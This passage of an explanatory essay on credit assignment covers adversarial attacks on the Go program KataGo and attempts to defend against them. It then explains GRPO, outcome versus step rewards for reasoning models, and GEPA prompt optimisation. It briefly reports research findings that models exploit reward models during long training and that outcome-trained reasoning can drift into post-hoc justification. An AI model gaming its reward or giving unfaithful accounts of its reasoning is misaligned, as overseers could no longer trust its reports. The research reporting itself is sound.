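This adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting much stronger than the best human players, and 72% at 10 million visits. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet amateurs can beat it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a human can capture the inner group, which has few liberties and no way out, before the loop is in danger.

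People can also carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. According to *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games.

### Training on the losing positions

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the attack. Wu added more positions as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played on from these positions without being given a rule about loops, and the search and the game results corrected its estimates in the usual way.

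In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that the network's judgements had soon begun to improve, mostly in positions only a few moves before the capture, and that earlier positions would take longer. Credit was passing back from the outcome to earlier positions, much as it did for some of the people choosing colours in Fu and Anderson's experiment.

The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, trained new adversaries against the newer networks.

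| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the added positions | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
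| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger loop | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo's defences were getting worse. The added positions and deeper search both made KataGo harder to beat. But even after Wu added positions in February 2024 from both attacks on the December network, the May network lost to another cyclic attack, which used a bigger, more elongated loop. Each adversary, counting the earlier ones it was developed from, had used at most 13% as much computing as the network it attacked.

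In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a loop, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a shape where it would normally capture one back. The adversary arranges the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which most versions of the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Deeper search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the cyclic ones.

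### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps Wu added too few examples. Tseng and colleagues used many more. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

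Within each round, KataGo, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was facing. The final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack, meaning one that doesn't adapt to the defence, took little compute compared with attacking. So training fixed the errors KataGo had already met, without an explanation of its decisions.

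The defence didn't protect KataGo from the next adversary. After the last round of defence, a final adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

All these adversaries attacked loops. The loops differed in size, position, and the stones inside them, but these differences barely affect how hard the attack is for a person to stop. The training also weakened the network in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the version trained for all nine rounds.

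### A different kind of network

Other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness. Like KataGo at the time, they used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network might have trouble following a long chain of stones all the way round.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from any parts of the board within a single layer. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied the fault from KataGo. They estimate that it matched the top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary retrained to attack it won 78% of games, even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which loses to amateurs and was never trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

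Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024). It reduced the average squared error in recognizing circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and the chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the test used positions from Wang and colleagues' original attack. After training on examples of that attack, KataGo could also resist it, but still lost to new variants.

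### Wu's hypothesis

Wu suggested a cause in 2023, in a comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network has to pass information about a long group from stone to stone, one step per layer. An easy way to count the group's liberties is to keep a running total from one side of the group to the other, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

This works for a line of stones. Suppose three stones in a row have 2, 0 and 3 liberties. The middle stone receives 2 from the left and 3 from the right, which gives the correct total of 5.

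In a loop, the counts never reach an end, so the same liberties can be counted more than once. Suppose a loop of 20 stones has 6 liberties. After the counts have gone all the way round in both directions, a stone with no liberties of its own has received 6 from each side, for a total of 12, and another lap would add more. A loop that appears to have 12 liberties doesn't seem to need defending, so the program plays elsewhere while its opponent fills the 6 that exist.

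To avoid this, the network would have to track what it had already counted, which takes up more of its capacity. Wu guessed that large loops whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training would have done little to favor the better method. The simple count would be right almost everywhere in the training data, like the shortcuts that image classifiers learn. Wu was over 70% confident that this account was broadly right, or at least that the network's design and the shortage of examples were the main reasons.

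The best evidence comes from changing one thing in a position at a time. When Wu broke the loop, the misjudgement went away, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Adding the connection that closed the loop brought the error back, but other changes, such as filling an eye or removing a liberty, did not. This strongly suggests that the loop causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network is counting liberties twice.

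RobertJasiek asked whether Wu was guessing about what happens inside the network, and Wu replied that the account was definitely not proven. A colleague had done a little unpublished work on the network's internal activity. Another researcher, who commented on the same essay as Wu, mentioned a group that had studied a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far".

The transformer's failure is some evidence against the part of the hypothesis about network design, because a transformer doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. But it could have learned to do something similar, and Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not fail. The shortage of loops in self-play would affect both kinds of network.

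Wu described a different faulty rule in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026). Players usually treat an eye as false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a loop can survive with two eyes that look false by this test. Wu added that people still aren't entirely sure why networks misjudge these positions.

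None of the repairs described here used the idea about counting, but they did use the simpler diagnosis that loops cause trouble. Wu had to know that to choose which positions to add. So even this correction by examples depended on a partial explanation, which the developer had but the network did not.

### The fault in 2026

In the same interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the deeper problem is unsolved. Loops can differ in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in the groups around them, and some combination will probably still defeat the network. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *Go Lives* (2026), that contributors still look for positions KataGo misreads so they can train it on them.

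KataGo gained a transformer network in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention loops. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to the cyclic attack, so the new design alone is no reason to assume that the fault is gone.

### Would an explanation have removed the fault?

Someone who has learned how a loop of stones can die can usually apply the idea to loops of any size, while KataGo had to be corrected for one variant after another. Wu similarly says that people often understand the key concept after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of very many combinations. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that KataGo failed because it had no explanation.

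But KataGo may have seen too few variants of the attack. The nine rounds provided plenty of games, but each adversary tended to use its own version of the attack over and over. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Testing this would take a lot of computing, because in their experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

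The weakness could also come from the training method. A program that plays only itself never faces an opponent that can exploit its blind spot, because the opponent has the same one. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose the weakness and remove it without anyone explaining it.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because nobody can keep a human player's state of mind fixed and try out millions of games against it. People might have similar weaknesses if someone could. Still, amateurs easily avoid this particular blunder, and that difference needs explaining.

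An explanation would not have been enough to fix the flaw anyway. The researchers knew enough to tell a beginner how to stop the attack, but KataGo can't use verbal instructions, and its network has no separate term for loops that someone could edit, as doctors could edit the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The passing trick was easier to fix. The researchers could state exactly when a pass is safe, so they added a rule outside the network that stopped the trick completely, and the modified program still won about 46% of its games against the original. Such a rule is much harder to write for loops because there are so many kinds.

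A fairer test would start with a correction based on Wu's hypothesis, such as a network that tracks which stones it has already counted. Researchers could train this network and an ordinary one on the same games, then train new adversaries against both.

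## Reasoning models rewarded only for the final answer

KataGo's search gives its network feedback on every move. A language model learning to solve mathematics problems often gets only a single mark of right or wrong for an answer that may run to thousands of words, and the mark doesn't show which step was wrong. MENACE learned from about as little information, but its games lasted only a few moves.

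A reward based only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes training on such rewards as a standard part of post-training for language models.

### Making rewarded decisions more likely

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it scores every possible token, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. Each draw is a decision, so a 5,000-token answer contains 5,000 decisions.

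Backpropagation can't start from the mark, because the mark comes from checking the final answer, and a check has no slope. But backpropagation can work out how to change the weights to make any particular token more likely. Policy gradient methods use this. (A policy is whatever a learner uses to choose its actions, here the network.) After each attempt they change the weights by

step size × R × Σ ∇ log p(token),

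where R is the reward, the sum covers every token in the attempt, and ∇ log p(token) is the gradient of the logarithm of that token's probability. If R is positive, every decision in the attempt becomes more likely, whether or not it helped.

Suppose a model starts a problem by factorizing half the time and by substituting the other half. Factorizing leads to the right answer in 60% of attempts and substituting in 40%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Because the two options are equally likely, each rewarded attempt raises the score of the option it used by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, before multiplying by the step size. In 100 attempts, factorizing earns about 30 rewards and substituting about 20. The score for factorizing therefore rises by about 15 and falls by about 10, a net rise of about 5, even though about 20 attempts pushed the model towards the worse option.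 In general, the average push follows the slope of the expected reward, although that slope can't be determined from a single attempt.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski compares rewarding only the outcome to paying a chief executive a share of the quarter's profit without knowing whether the executive deserved it. Some bonuses will reward bad decisions, but over enough quarters these mistakes should cancel out.

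### Comparing answers to the same question

The noise can take a very long time to cancel out, so most methods reduce it by comparing each reward with the expected reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method, trains a second network called a critic to predict the final reward from each point in the answer. The critic is usually about as large as the model. The final reward is also hard to predict when answers are long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

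*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that does without the critic, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model gives eight answers, and the two right ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that every token in an answer gets that answer's score. Two arithmetic slips that happen to cancel in a right answer therefore both get +1.73, and a perfect first page gets −0.58 if one slip at the end makes the answer wrong.

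A right answer counts for more when fewer of the others are right. If only one of the eight answers were right, it would get +2.65. But if all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO often samples many answers per question because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same question. The full method also limits how much one update can change a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

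GRPO can distinguish between steps when answers overlap. Suppose four of the eight answers open with the same sentence, and both right answers are among them. The tokens of that sentence get +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice, which averages +0.58. The other four openings each get −0.58. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that a shared opening in effect earns the average reward of all the answers that continue from it, and that such overlaps are very common in practice. Sampling a group of answers therefore tests a shared opening on several continuations. Later steps usually appear in only one answer, so they aren't tested this way.

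### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used GRPO on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model that had only learned to predict text, mostly from web pages and e-books, and trained it to solve problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. A simple program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its working and its answer in the right places, but not for the quality of the working.

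During 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over repeated attempts raised this to 86.7%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its working and try other approaches when one failed. DeepSeek did not reward checking or provide examples of it during this stage.

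The first model's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, first on thousands of readable solutions and later with a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered R1's performance. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning problems, whether they scored whole answers or single steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training. The method therefore worked best where a program could check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which it could not mark reliably, and described tasks such as writing as an open challenge. Other researchers have since applied similar training to tool-using agents, information search and reward models.

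R1-Zero's success shows that a learner can improve greatly at a complex task without having any of its errors explained. However, DeepSeek notes that the model's original training data already contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions that could be rewarded when their final answers were right. This mattered because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer.

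Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of training makes models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, without teaching them new ones. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them with enough attempts. This suggests that the training also made some solutions less likely.

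In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that many of the untrained model's successes were lucky guesses. They counted an attempt as a success only if another language model judged that the reasoning was correct as well as the answer. The trained model stayed ahead on this measure even at 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that the reward improved the reasoning and not just the guessing, although it depends on how reliable the judge is.

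### Right answers and sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average, as long as correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly. Those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest reach it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.439. An attempt with correct reasoning has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.439 = +1.46, and one with faulty reasoning has an average advantage of −0.36.

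If the questions are yes-or-no, faulty reasoning may reach the right answer half the time. The average advantages then shrink to +0.65 for good reasoning and −0.16 for faulty reasoning, so training needs more attempts to separate the two. And if the model has a shortcut that works as well as careful reasoning, careful reasoning no longer earns more reward.

Yu and colleagues found that this happens often. They trained small language models with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much the final answer depended on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with that answer's probability after the full reasoning. If the two probabilities are close at every cut, the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

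Training generally improved the accuracy of the most closely studied model, which had three billion weights. But in 19 of the 40 tasks, its answers came to depend less on its reasoning. By the end of training, the measure of this dependence was close to zero in 18 tasks. In 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

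To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy was about the same or better on the tasks where reasoning had scored lowest on both measures. The model had not needed the reasoning on those tasks, so the reward did nothing to keep it useful, and the reasoning ended up closer to a post-hoc justification. They corrected this either by showing the model a small set of good solutions first or by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer and was clear enough to check. The added reward did not lower accuracy.

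### Changing the weights at random

Evolution strategies try out different versions of the model, whereas GRPO tries out different answers. They make many copies of the model, change each copy's weights slightly at random, and score each copy on the task. They then move the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Each copy only has to run forwards, so the method needs no backpropagation.

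The earlier two-weight network shows how this works. It computed w2 × w1 × x, with w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, x = 1 and a target of 2, and its gradient was (−2, −0.5). Suppose we know only the loss and try four copies:

| Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.14 | 0.370 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.84 | 0.673 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.26 | 0.274 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.76 | 0.769 |

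Comparing the first two copies suggests raising w1 and lowering w2, but w2 should be raised too. The benefit of raising w1 hid the harm of lowering w2, much as a right answer can hide a bad step. Comparing the last two copies suggests raising both. Averaging the two comparisons gives estimated slopes of −2.00 for w1 and −0.48 for w2, almost exactly the true gradient.

Four copies are enough for two weights, but a language model has billions. A 2019 analysis found that the difficulty of searching this way grows with the square of the number of weights, which made it look hopeless for large models. However, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results on several benchmarks from fine-tuning models with billions of weights this way, perhaps because a pretrained model needs only a modest adjustment. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that training a language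 model from scratch takes far more copies than earlier fine-tuning methods used.

The method can also use rewards that are hard to use with backpropagation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies it to a model's knowledge of what it knows. The reward there depends on how the model's direct answer to a question fits with a separate output, its answer to a question about that answer.

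Evolution strategies use even less information about an error than GRPO does. They assign credit to whole sets of weights without identifying which token caused the error.

### Rewarding each step

An alternative is to judge each step of the working. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school word problems. Models rewarded for final answers got about as many problems right as models judged on each step, but made more errors in their working. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these judgements was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

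Such judgements are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate them. One popular method restarts the model from a given step many times and checks whether any continuation reaches the right answer. This does test a counterfactual, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong step can still lead to a right answer if the model recovers later.

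How one turns these trials into a reward also matters. Suppose a careless step lowers a solution's probability of reaching the right answer from 90% to 80%, while a clever step in another solution raises it from 10% to 50%. If the reward is the probability after the step, the careless step gets 0.8 and the clever one 0.5. If the reward is the change in probability, they get −0.1 and +0.4. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding the change leads to the best policy, while rewarding the probability itself can lead to a worse one.

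### When the final score is enough

Jia and colleagues' main result is that step-level rewards may not be necessary. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with a total score that is the sum of unseen rewards for its steps. It can estimate the step rewards from these totals, much as you could compare prices from restaurant bills that show only the total. If coffee and cake cost 7, coffee and soup cost 9, and tea and cake cost 6, then soup costs 2 more than cake and coffee costs 1 more than tea. Tea and soup must therefore cost 8, even if nobody has ordered them together.

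The learner does this by choosing the step rewards that minimize the squared difference between their sum and the recorded total, added up over all the attempts. It can then use any method designed for step-level rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting error in judging a policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The error grows only as a power of H. If each attempt has twice as many steps, the learner needs eight times as many attempts to guarantee the same accuracy, assuming C stays the same.

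C measures how well the data covers the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the policy would take that action there and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose an attempt has 50 independent two-way choices, and the recorded attempts made each one by tossing a coin. A policy that always picks the first option is well covered, with a C of 2, because half the attempts picked that option at each step. But the full sequence of 50 first options would turn up only once in about a quadrillion attempts. Jia and colleagues show that data about individual steps is enough to learn from totals, as it was for the tea and soup. Researchers had assumed that data about whole sequences was required.

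They conclude that if step-level rewards work better in practice, this is probably because the algorithms are weak, not because the scores lack information. But one bad step can make a whole mathematics answer wrong, so the answer's mark is not a sum of marks for its steps. The coverage condition is also hard for language models to meet, because if a "situation" is all the text written so far, situations near the end of a long answer hardly ever occur twice.

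### When the final score is not enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the difficulty of learning from total scores depends heavily on whether each total is a sum of step-level rewards. When it is, they prove that learning from totals takes about H⁴/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. The best known lower bound with step-level rewards is about H³/ε², so learning from totals alone takes roughly H times as many attempts.

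When the score is 1 only if every step is right, the number of attempts needed to learn a task of H steps can grow as 2^H, even if every step is well covered. For example, a lock with 20 switches might open for only one setting. Someone who learned how many switches were right would soon work out the setting, but a lock that only opens or stays shut gives the same result for 19 right switches as for none. According to Ren and Xie's bound, a learner needs at least 262,144 random attempts at such a lock to get its expected shortfall below one-eighth. With step-level rewards, a few attempts would show the right position of every switch.

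R1-Zero's rewards were all-or-nothing, but its attempts weren't random. It already solved 15.6% of the competition problems before training, so on many problems it had most of the steps right.

Another obstacle is that later steps can obscure what an early step did. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats both factory lines and chains of reasoning as a series of stages with a single test at the end. Each stage leaves the work in some condition, such as sound or faulty, and the next stage may change it. Suppose each stage has a 4% chance of turning sound work faulty or faulty work sound. With each stage, it becomes harder to tell whether the work started out sound or faulty, because it could have changed along the way.

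Emadi measures how different two sets of outcomes are using a quantity called χ²-divergence, which is zero if they are identical. Each stage multiplies it by at most a factor η, the contraction. In the sound-or-faulty example, η = (1 − 2 × 0.04)² ≈ 0.85. If a good and a bad version of some step initially differ by Δ², then after k more stages the final results differ by at most η^k × Δ². Telling the two apart takes roughly one over that number of attempts. With n attempts, the earliest step that a learner can judge from final results is therefore about

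ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end.

In Emadi's example, a semiconductor line has 50 stages, η is 0.85, Δ² is 0.2 and there are 10,000 test wafers. The horizon is ln(2,000)/ln(1/0.85) = 7.60/0.163, or about 47 steps. The first few stages are farther than that from the final test, so the factory needs at least one check along the way. Doubling the number of wafers would extend the horizon by only about four steps. On a line with 100 stages, judging the first stage from the final test would take nearly 50 million wafers. But if η were 0.90, the horizon would be 72 steps and the final test would be enough for the 50-stage line.

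Emadi argues that this explains why critics trained on outcome rewards often give nearly the same prediction at every early step. They may be making the best prediction that the data allows. Sampling more answers to each question, as GRPO does, helps only a little, because the answers resemble one another. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, even an unlimited number of answers provides no more information than ten independent ones. A check partway through helps much more, because the signal from earlier steps then has to last only until the check.

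This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, under which the number of attempts grows as a power of H when C stays small. Emadi states that the equivalent of C in Emadi's setting grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the theorem still holds but its guarantee is nearly useless. The scoring also differs, because Emadi's final test gives only a pass or fail, and in the tasks that matter most here a pass requires every step to be right. A process with 100 steps that are each 99% reliable gets 99 steps right on average but passes only 37% of the time.

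Emadi's limit may matter less in practice than it sounds. A step is hard to judge from the final result because it hardly affects that result. At the horizon in the semiconductor example, the remaining difference is about 1 in 10,000. If about half the wafers pass, a good version of the step changes the pass rate by roughly half a percentage point. A learner that can't detect this change loses little by getting that one step wrong, though losses from many such steps could add up. The limit matters more to someone who wants to rely on the steps themselves, for example to reuse an early result in another problem.

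### Learning to check steps without step-level rewards

An outcome reward can also teach a model to find faulty steps. Fan and colleagues trained a language model to judge proposed solutions to problems. The model wrote out its thoughts, labelled each step of the solution right or wrong, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depended only on the verdict, but GRPO gave the same advantage to every token in the response, including the step labels, even though nobody had checked those labels.

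The judge became much better at finding the first wrong step. One model with four billion weights improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of this skill, after training on 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong overall. Two earlier methods, which learn step scores from outcomes without writing out reasoning, scored 26.7 and 28.6 with a similar model and the same number of solutions.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. The information that the judge's thoughts contain about the steps is at least

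This quantity equals the uncertainty about the verdict before thinking, minus both the uncertainty due to the judge's errors and the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once every step is known.

Suppose either verdict is equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. Let the third be 0.1 bits. For the judge to be this reliable, the thoughts must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about which steps are right.

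The bound doesn't help if the judge can guess the verdict at a glance, or if the steps don't determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains when the judge assessed agents using tools to carry out tasks, where a wrong step often doesn't determine the outcome. In that setting, the same model improved from 43.7% to 49.1%.

This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, even though the two look opposed. An outcome reward preserves only the reasoning that a model needs for its answer. A judge that must find the error to give the right verdict learns to find errors, but if a model can solve a puzzle without its written reasoning, that reasoning may get worse. Although the judge was trained without explanations, it could partly explain its verdicts by pointing to the step where a solution went wrong.

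### Is there a hidden model in "model-free" learning?

Researchers call methods like GRPO model-free because these methods learn which actions to take without learning to predict the results. Demski argues that they rely on a model anyway, because to turn a reward into a change in behaviour, a learner needs some model of which actions the reward depends on.

A company whose profits fall usually has a fairly detailed idea of why. It can separate weak sales from high costs, and it knows that a recession may reduce profits whether or not its strategy is good. A model-free learner avoids such questions because someone has divided its experience into episodes, such as single games of Go, and it treats each reward as depending only on what happened in the same episode. Animals can't divide their lives into unrelated episodes. Learners can do without fixed episodes, but they then generally have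 to return to similar situations many times so that undeserved rewards cancel out.

Demski thinks this problem is specific to learning how to act. When a prediction is wrong, the learner sees what it should have predicted, but when an action turns out badly, it doesn't see what the alternatives would have brought. The results of those alternatives are the missing record in Pearl and Mackenzie's argument. A critic supplies a substitute by learning to predict how well things will go from each point. If its prediction falls after an action, the action was probably bad. Demski counts the critic as a model too, although it predicts only one number.

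Demski admits that evolution looks like a counterexample, because it improves organisms without predicting anything. Some sets of genes leave more descendants than others. But people who use artificial evolution have to decide what to select for, and an animal can't use natural selection to learn during its own lifetime.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that a simple policy gradient method learns without a critic, a second part that makes predictions, though adding one might let it learn from fewer attempts. Demski replied that the method still depends on episodes. The reader then suggested dropping episodes and letting each reward credit all past actions, with less credit for older ones. Demski first called this a fixed and poor model of which actions matter, but then largely conceded the point, since actions that get undeserved blame will also get undeserved credit, so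 the errors should average out. The declining credit could also express how much the learner cares about distant rewards. Demski accepted the method as a plausible counterexample but suspected that it still requires situations to recur.

Another reader proposed rerunning a group decision, removing each contributor in turn, and rewarding each one by how much worse the result was without them. This is close to the idea behind Shapley values. Demski answered that a learner acting in the real world can't rerun a decision unless it has a model to rerun it in.

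DeepSeek set up R1-Zero's training to satisfy every assumption that Demski lists. Each question was an episode, the model attempted it 16 times from the same starting point, and nothing outside the answer could affect the reward. In other settings, these assumptions can be badly wrong. If an assistant's reward were the monthly sales of the shop it works for, a policy gradient would reinforce whatever the assistant wrote in December, even if sales rose only because of holiday shopping.

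Such assumptions are knowledge about causes, but they don't explain an error. They only confine the blame to the tokens of one answer, as the justifications in the bicycle example confined it to the battery and the bulb. Because they are the same for every attempt, right or wrong, they can't account for why a particular one failed. A critic comes closer, since a sudden fall in its prediction marks where an attempt started to go wrong, but the fall doesn't show why. Demski's argument therefore supports the claim that someone has to know, or arrange, what a reward can depend on before a learner can use it, which is weaker than the claim that learners must explain their errors.

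## Written diagnoses as a training signal

A language model, unlike a critic, can read the record of a failed attempt and write an explanation of why it failed. This explanation can carry far more information than a mark of right or wrong, but it can also be false, which a correctly calculated gradient cannot.

### From retrying a task to rewriting the instructions

Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea. It is a method for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, for example by searching or running code. When the agent fails, it writes a critique of what it did and reads it before trying again, while its weights stay the same. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) counts Reflexion among the methods that turned prompt-writing from a search for wording that happened to work into a form of learning.

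Reflexion and many of its successors have the agent retry the same task until it succeeds. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) object that the agent has to start from scratch on the next task, and that many tasks can't be repeated anyway. They trained a model to read the records of a few attempts and write instructions for tasks it had not seen. During training, they scored each set of instructions by rerunning the recorded tasks with it, and used GRPO to reinforce the better ones. The trained model wrote more useful instructions than an untrained one for most of the new task types. So an outcome reward can teach a model to write useful instructions without anyone grading them directly.

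Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a more general method. It improves the written instructions, or prompts, of a system that may call a language model several times, for example once to search and once to answer. GEPA repeats four steps:

1. It picks one version of the system from a pool and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. It shows a language model the prompt for one part of the system, the record of each run, the score, and any text from the grading, such as a compiler's error message.
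3. The language model works out what went wrong and rewrites that prompt.
4. GEPA reruns the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score hasn't risen, it discards the change. If it has, the new version joins the pool and GEPA tests it on a separate validation set.

One of the systems answered questions that need facts from several documents. The prompt for its second search was a single line, an instruction to write a search query based on the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice, including a warning not to repeat the question. If the first search found the population of one parish but the question was about the wider region, the advice was to search for the region.

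GEPA keeps every version that does best on at least one validation task, unless another version makes it redundant. It then picks one of these at random to work on, favoring those that lead on more tasks. This gives it a chance to build on a version with a poor average score, which may contain a lesson that the highest-scoring version lacks.

### GEPA and GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each task.

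| Score (%) | Before | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against sources) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
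| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average, and Agrawal and colleagues report that it needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. The 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GRPO did worse than the untrained model on that task, which makes it an odd choice for measuring GRPO's speed. On average, GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO in total, which is still a large reduction, and most of them were for validation. But GRPO may have had too few attempts to reach its full performance, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects give it hundreds of thousands.

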